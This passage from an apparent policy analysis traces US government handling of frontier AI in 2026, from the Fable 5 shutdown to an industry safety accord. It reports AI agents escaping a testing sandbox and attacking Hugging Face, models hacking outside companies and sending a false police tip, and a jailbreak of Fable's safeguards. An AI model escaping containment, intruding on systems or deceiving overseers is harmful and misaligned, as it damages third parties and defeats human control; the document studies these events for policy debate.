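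Officials had started to react before the release. Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026), a blog's copy of an Axios story, describes a call about a week before it in which Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about safeguards and possible cyberattacks. Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, also met the heads of large banks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* calls the call with tech companies an "ad-hoc AI safety summit". Fourteen months earlier, Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

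Anthropic then wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and the White House objected. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials cited security, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the added companies and its government customers. Anthropic denied having such a shortage. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. The government was therefore trying to limit the model's spread while getting more of it for itself. At the same time, it was defending in court the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

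On May 5, about a month after the release, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing safeguards matters because tests of a model with safeguards in place mostly measure the safeguards. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's priorities. CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, said the work was essential to understanding frontier AI and "its national security implications".

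### The order Trump nearly signed

By then the White House was discussing a more formal process. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Just Security, a legal and policy forum, credits the remark with helping the idea gain ground. In mid-May Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to praise officials for managing "novel security threats" from AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

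Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. He said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Sacks, now outside the White House, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had both lobbied against the order, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026).

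Their victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The main change was to shorten the government's early look at a model from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel and now at the lobbying firm BGR, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts that companies had complained about.

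In between, Vance gave the clearest public account of his own worries in a May 28 speech at the Air Force Academy. He told the graduates that his greatest worry about AI was "how it will change warfare" and that decisions about killing "must be made by humans" (New York Post, 2026, *Vance tells Air Force graduates he worries 'the most' about AI*). He was concerned about commanders handing their decisions to a machine, a different danger from the runaway systems he had discussed in Rome the year before.

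### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is mostly about defending computers. It tells agencies to harden military and civilian networks, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and coordinate the repairs. The part about testing models takes up one section, and works as follows:

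1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, along with a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
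4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model next, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before everyone else has it.

In the text, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners. The public release comes later, so the public could wait longer than a month. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as the last month before public release.

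This is a better use of a short lead than anything the 2025 Action Plan had proposed. But the order only sets up access. It includes no safety standard that models must pass, and no procedure for officials to follow if a model turns out to be too dangerous to release.

The order's tests also cover only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons or models that deceive people or evade human control. CAISI can still examine those subjects under its own agreements, but the order gives it no role by name. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cyber-defense agency, lead the work and consult other offices, including NIST, which houses CAISI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead evaluation because it already has the established testing program.

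Trump's drafters added a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House went further in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. It denied that it was overseeing AI models at all and called such oversight "government overreach".

### June 12

Ten days after Trump signed the disclaimer, the government took two models off the market.

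Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

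*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the probable legal route. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public rulemaking, and had already done so to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, though he is unsure whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was insufficient.

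The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sacks, who defended the government from outside it, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the method made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product "over safety". Eight months earlier, he had accused the company of exaggerating the dangers of AI.

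Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen the method find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could also find. It said that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked universally. It argued that no developer could promise perfect resistance, so requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow method would stop nearly all new releases.

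These accounts are hard to judge between because the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, but its claim about rival models was specific, and if that claim was right, pulling Fable alone did little for security. Amazon researchers reported the flaw, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and the company began restoring access on July 1. This outcome fits the government's account slightly better, although Anthropic had lost its best products for 19 days and so had reason to add safeguards whether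 or not it thought they were needed.

Many people suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the episode as another round of the feud between the two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this reading more plausible by celebrating the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

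OpenAI's experience counts against Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon as the explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. Lee (2026) concludes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the GPT-5.6 case showed Anthropic was not a special case. The feud may still explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. In a statement quoted by RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved GPT-5.6.

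### A framework in secret

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they had finished by the August 1 deadline. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that staff went over it on August 4 with a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The staff also told the companies that the White House would not publish it.

Outsiders' knowledge comes largely from people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a framework that applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Several officials would share the review, and many companies with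 weaker models would probably be left out. The framework does not apply to released open models.

There is a decent argument for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might teach attackers something. That argument doesn't apply to the rules about who takes part, who sees the model and how long a review can last. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) also reported that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining.

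Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the list of participants and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. But in early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

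CAISI's work may have become less public too. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on leading models' abilities. If so, the instruction seems not to have covered Chinese models, since CAISI's published evaluations include one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released only on June 13.

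### Licensing in practice

The June order does not create a license, meaning permission that a company must have before it may do something. Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it cited no statute that would support licensing and Congress had not passed a new one. The export letter ten days later showed that the government could get a similar result by other means.

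In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research organization, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for Lawfare. He makes the argument more fully in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the standard for the strongest models, helps decide who gets them first, and has delayed or reversed two companies' releases. After June 12, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. People on the right had reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval system and said the point had been proved by the end of June.

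The America First Policy Institute, a research group friendly to Trump, offers a more benign explanation. It says OpenAI already gave trusted defenders early access to its models, and the order makes such programs standard. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic limited Mythos before anyone in government told it to, and a company that already plans a staged release loses little by giving officials access first. But in June, officials overruled plans by both Anthropic and OpenAI for wider releases.

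Conner's label therefore fits what happened that month. Whether it still fits depends on what officials would do to a company that declined to take part, and nobody outside the process knows that. The system is worse than licensing in one respect, because an applicant for an ordinary license can read the standard and can usually appeal. Conner gives a hypothetical in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, without anybody finding out. No published rule would prevent this.

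Anthropic favors giving the government power to block unsafe releases. It wants the law to set out a process for this that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Compared with Biden's measures

| | Biden, 2023 to January 2025 | Trump, April to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act for reports; voluntary agreements for tests | No statute named in the June order; probably export law for the June 12 letter |
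| Which models | Those above a published amount of training computation | Those above a classified level of hacking ability, if closed |
| Duties of companies | Report training, security and test results | None in the order; one binding export directive |
| Subjects of testing | Biological weapons, hacking, influence on events, self-replication | Hacking under the order; other security risks under CAISI's agreements |
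| Lead agencies | Commerce, with NSA and Energy for classified tests | NSA, Treasury and CISA, with Commerce consulted |
| Effect on releases | None | Two Anthropic models offline for 19 days; GPT-5.6 limited for 12 |
| Openness | Public order, some published results | Public order, secret framework |

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the June order a "rehash" of proposals that included Biden's (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*). The basic idea that government should see powerful models early is the same, but the details have changed a good deal. Biden required companies to report but never interfered with a release, whereas Trump's officials stopped two products even though his order requires nothing of companies.

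Trump's threshold is better than Biden's in one way, because it tests what a model can do instead of measuring the computation used to train it. Computation is only a rough sign of danger, since models differ in how efficiently they use it, and a model below the line can be more dangerous than one above it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the capability test a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's order, though the center would like the review to be mandatory. The argument for the test holds for hacking, the only danger that the benchmark in Trump's order measures. Biden's order required more for biological weapons and for models that copy themselves or evade oversight.

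Companies had cheered the repeal of Biden's rules. By late June, however, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation, under which they at least knew in advance what they had to do.

### Whether officials had become "doomers"

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued in May that the administration had come to share fears it once mocked. He wrote that a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials now belonged to what Sacks had once called the "doomer industrial complex".

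The case for a conversion is stronger now than when he made it. Safety advocates had said for years that models would gain dangerous abilities faster than institutions could prepare, that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products, and that government might one day have to stop a release. Between April and July, Trump's officials acted on all three points, even though doing so somewhat weakened the American position in the race with China, which they had put ahead of almost everything else. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model with no borders the day after Fable became unavailable, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even the cut from 90 days to 30 supports this reading, because a president who thought the danger imaginary would have had no reason to accept 30.

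Tests of hacking ability also measure part of what would let a model escape its developer's control, because an escaped model would probably have to break into other computers to keep running. A government can later extend a review process built for one danger to cover others.

But almost everything officials wrote down concerned human attackers and national defense. The order refers to "external threats", theft by adversaries and America's "global AI dominance", and directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The June 12 letter sorted users by citizenship. Mythos 5 came back with clearance for US organizations, though a model that threatened everyone would be no safer if only Americans used it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, interprets the order and the letter as the securitization of frontier AI. That seems right,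 and officials were trying to protect the United States in particular.

The timing of the tests reveals more about the government's concerns than its language does. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, rather than early versions. That makes sense when testing for hacking, since attackers will use the released version. It is much too late when testing for loss of control, because the developer may already have been using the model for months to write code and run experiments, with whatever access that work requires. A government worried about escape would want to test the model before the developer began using it internally, and would check whether it deceives its supervisors as well as whether it can break into a network.

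Newton is right that Mythos persuaded officials AI could be very dangerous, but they adopted only the part of the safety advocates' case that an intelligence agency would have recognized anyway. Other countries may still benefit, because a fix to Microsoft's software protects customers everywhere, including in China.

On the scale of words, institutions and sacrifices, the response to hacking went further than anything Biden did about AI developers. It had agencies, deadlines and a testing program, and it briefly kept American companies from selling their best models. That sacrifice was partly accidental, since Commerce had aimed its letter at foreigners and the shutdown reached Americans because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. On loss of control, the June order fell below the level Biden had barely reached. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one that evades human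 oversight through deception, while Trump's would include such a model only if it was also good at hacking.

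## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and Trump's response

Trump's June order prepared for people who would use AI to hack, but that summer AI systems broke into outside computers without their developers intending it. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that in July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a secure testing space, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site stores code for AI developers. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, AI programs that act on their own, were involved. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's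 Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's cases happened during tests of hacking skill, so the models were doing roughly what their developers had asked, but on real computers. Still, no criminal or foreign government was directing them. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that the models had discounted evidence that the computers were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though without trying to conceal anything. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), gives a darker account of the summer's hacks as a whole, describing them as showing that AI agents can conspire to deceive humans. There were now real, though small, examples of loss of control, which Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included and Trump's had left out.

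### The warnings

In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

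On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and were gambling with everyone's lives by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He most feared AI that makes itself smarter without human involvement. He told WPLG's reporter that AI might hack critical infrastructure or build "extinction-level bioweapons", and that systems as independent as current ones but much more capable "could cause extreme havoc".

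Coxon had made a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and two of them supported it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said that people who believed this kept working because of commercial incentives and because they thought less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. This is the race framing applied to companies, with each laboratory giving the same reason for not stopping that Vance gave in Rome for the United States. More than 1,000 AI workers also petitioned the US government as calls for regulation grew, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), so it is hard to treat Coxon as one disaffected employee.

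Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more cautious case four days later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the good that AI could do, such as curing most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei had long argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of those benefits or leave AI to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore build carefully and get companies to compete on safety. He now thought this was not enough, and that companies also had to slow the rate at which models gained abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

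Amodei changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, ABC News reports. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more. He proposed a three-step framework for pacing development. *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we owe it to humanity to try". Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the plan. Altman added that no amount of American competitive pressure justified recklessness, and that the industry needed the government's help with international coordination.

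Coxon and Hubinger warned of human extinction, while Amodei's nearest-term forecast was of an economic disaster from which people could recover. Journalists and officials tended to treat these warnings as one, though someone skeptical about extinction could still accept everything Amodei said about the coming year.

The warnings were an attempt at macrosecuritization by people with unusual standing, since they build the systems they were warning about. The attempt found an audience abroad. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "unprecedented risks", and a French diplomatic source said the Security Council would meet on AI the following week. Trump was the audience with the most power over the American companies.

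### "It will not happen"

By September 11, Trump had dismissed most of the concern and said that the United States must not fall behind China, according to WPLG. On September 14, he replied at length in six posts on Truth Social, his social media site. The posts contain at least four arguments and many insults.

In his first argument, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and he mocked the idea of robots marching into cities. He supported this claim by comparing the AI threat to global warming and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links to Russia, which he also calls hoaxes.

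It is reasonable to doubt that AI will kill everyone. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment, nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a number, and breaking into a website for programmers is far from ending the species. But Trump did not make those arguments, and marching robots have little to do with what Coxon described, since hacking a power grid or engineering a disease requires no robots. Doubt about the probability also doesn't make it zero. If the true chance were a tenth of Hubinger's figure, the expected loss would still be about 80 million lives, and a president should not dismiss a risk that large on a hunch.

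The phrase "all other things bad" also makes the denial much too broad, because it covers hacking by AI systems, which had already happened and which the companies had admitted.

Trump had one prominent ally in the industry, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has called the risks overblown. Trump phoned him that Monday during a podcast interview, and the two agreed on this point. Huang knows the technology well, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed AI development.

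### "A sick conspiracy"

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so Trump was also making a claim about motives. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" and the claim that the only reason for the attack was that the United States was ahead.

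He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", implying that the request was suspicious. But executives who ask for rules that would ruin them are probably worried about something other than money. His argument also contradicts an earlier one from Vance and David Sacks, who said that big AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

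The older story is the more plausible of the two. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everyone might preserve the leader's position. The same prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose every risk they can identify, so the warning is little evidence of whether Anthropic was sincere. Coxon is harder for either story to explain, because he gave up his job and left the industry.

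Trump also grouped very different people into one conspiracy. Many opponents of data centers object to the centers' electricity use and have no view on extinction. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the attacks on AI, but the day before, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning that AI endangered China's own security, citing Claude Mythos and an OpenAI hacking model. China's leaders would presumably be glad to see American laboratories slow down, but Chen's article suggests that they were also frightened.

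### "We already have tremendous power"

Third, Trump argued that the government needed no new rules. He wrote that it already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As proof, he cited his own record of stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*).

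The Trump administration took two Anthropic models off the market in June and got OpenAI to limit a third model. A president willing to use old laws aggressively can evidently stop a release within hours.

The summer's incidents, however, happened during development and testing, before there was any release to stop. The June order's voluntary reviews come too late to prevent such incidents, and export law would be a strange way to make a company contain its own experiments. Criminal law applies after the damage is done, and the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors would struggle to prove knowledge or intent against a company whose model broke in by mistake. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Common Dreams that no federal agency was capable of investigating a serious AI incident.

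This argument also undercuts the first two. If Trump had to stop Anthropic from doing something bad, there was something to guard against. A safeguard that consists of one president's judgment lasts only while he is in office and works only if he believes the warning when it comes, and Trump had just called this one a hoax.

### "Whoever wins AI — wins"

Trump's last and strongest argument was about China. "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote, adding that the United States was leading China and everyone else "by a lot" and that nobody should "kill the Golden Goose". Rules that bind only American companies would slow them down, which might let China catch up.

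Amodei shares much of this premise, since he too fears leaving AI to authoritarian powers. He and Trump disagree about how much of the American lead to give up. If the United States really is ahead by a lot, it can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, and Amodei said that progress would still seem fast. If even that would put the country behind, its lead is much smaller than Trump claimed.

Trump could reasonably object that nobody knows how long a slowdown would last. This concern is why Pachocki and Altman asked for international coordination, which would let the United States and China slow down together. The timing was good because Xi Jinping was due at the White House later that month. In his posts, Trump described China four or five times as the beneficiary of American restraint, but he never raised the possibility of asking its government to show restraint too.

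This is the only one of the four arguments that would still hold if the danger were real. A president could believe everything Hubinger said and still refuse to slow down alone. Nathan Sears expected great powers to behave this way. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that once administration officials treat American primacy in AI as a matter of national security, slowing down itself looks dangerous.

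Trump rejected the humanity framing, but he also offered a competing account of the threat, in which the American AI industry, the Golden Goose, was in danger from traitors at home and a rival abroad. Sears's theory explains less about a leader who treats the people giving the warning as the danger.

### The accord of September 29

Fifteen days later, Amodei joined Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Trump also signed the document, which he called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution.

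Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
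3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and sees that the company acts on them.

As written, the first layer is better than anything in the June order. It starts during training, which the summer's incidents show is a stage when problems can begin, and it includes alignment as well as hacking. Trump had called the whole subject a hoax two weeks earlier, so this was a large concession, though he didn't present it as one.

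But the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers gives the government a role, and the accord creates no penalty and no new legal duty. It notes that Congress or regulators may one day turn the measures into "laws or regulations". It also omits the slower pace Amodei had asked for. Basu summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI again, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president.

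Whether self-policing is enough depends on how companies handle bad news, and the evidence from that autumn is mixed. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a sacrifice no official had required. Yet one case, a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, dated from July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. An outside regulator might not have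 noticed sooner, but it could have set a deadline for telling the victims.

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). He also asked Congress to put the new name into law. Researchers had reserved "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, the kind Coxon fears. If agencies use the word for all AI, even chatbots and spam filters, officials will need another word for the systems the warnings were about, and a proposal to ban superintelligence, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting, will sound like a proposal to ban all AI. Trump was probably trying to promote the technology more than to cause confusion, since he likes to say it will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

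### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead the group, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its joint heads. The other members include Vance, Sacks, the defense and Treasury secretaries, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor.

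Trump made the force responsible for coordinating federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of "all Americans". It must also write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be. The report is due within 120 days, which is around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. Before then, the force's members are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI companies.

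The mandate puts leadership first and names Americans as the people to protect, so it stays within the race and national-security framings. An intelligence chief is a more natural choice for studying what enemies might do with AI or steal from it than for studying how a company loses control of its own model. Neither ABC News nor Ruberry lists the commerce secretary among the members, although his department houses CAISI.

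Still, the second job is new for this administration. In September Trump said the government already had all the power it needed, but in October he told senior officials to work out what its responsibility was, which at least leaves the question open.

### Guardrails, but nothing robust

Trump softened again in early November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

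The two remarks are consistent if a guardrail means something like the accord, which companies adopt themselves and can drop. They do partly retract his September claim of a hoax, because they accept that there are bad elements to manage. Taken literally, the November condition would allow a rule that narrowed or even erased the American lead, as long as it didn't leave the country "far behind", though Trump probably didn't choose the words that carefully.

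Trump's argument about China hardly changed. In September he used it to justify having no guardrails except himself, and by November he was using it to limit how strong guardrails could be. The denial and the talk of traitors were mostly tone, and he lost nothing when they faded. The substantive changes were the companies' written commitment to monitor models during training and the task force's duty to report. Both are institutional changes, but barely, because the accord has no enforcement and the task force so far has only a deadline. Neither requires an American company to slow down.

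The force's report could change that if Clayton and Ferguson recommend binding duties that begin during training. Trump would then have to decide whether a rule aimed at the summer's failures counts as a guardrail or as robust regulation.

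## Statements, hearings and bills in Congress

Trump could cancel Biden's reporting rule with a signature because Congress had never written it into law. After 2023, members of both parties repeatedly said they wanted binding rules for the companies that build the most dangerous AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, shows one enacted AI law from the current Congress, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people who publish sexual images of others without their consent.

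### Senators hear the warning, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as its senior Republican. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. He said that his worst fear was doing significant harm to the world only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he hadn't named it.

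In July the two senators heard from Yoshua Bengio and from Dario Amodei, who warned that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. By September the senators were proposing that a new oversight body license the most advanced models.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private forums that fall with technology executives, researchers and advocates, one of them partly about doomsday scenarios. Hickok and Rotenberg objected to the secrecy in a letter to Schumer at the time, and they call it a "consequential mistake" in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense and left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees. Because the forums were private, it is hard to tell whether senators heard the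 warnings about extinction and rejected them, or found research money easier to agree on.

A smaller group concentrated on extreme risks. In April 2024 Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed that the government track large purchases of computing hardware, require companies to notify it when they developed frontier models, and license the models' release. They limited their framework to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, so it covered misuse and largely left out loss of control. That December they turned it into a bill called the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney retired.

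### Loss of control comes up in the House

Members of the House raised the danger of losing control of AI in June 2025, at a hearing of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee studies competition with China, and much of the hearing was about winning. But Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by "any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it's safe". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues (Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*).

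Tokuda's question is among the clearest examples of humanity-level framing in Congress, because it did not matter to her which country the AI came from. Other members expressed the same worry in terms of competition with China. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but said its purpose was to limit what "our adversaries" might do with AI. That same week Krishnamoorthi and the committee's Republican chairman introduced a bill to stop the US government from using Chinese models.

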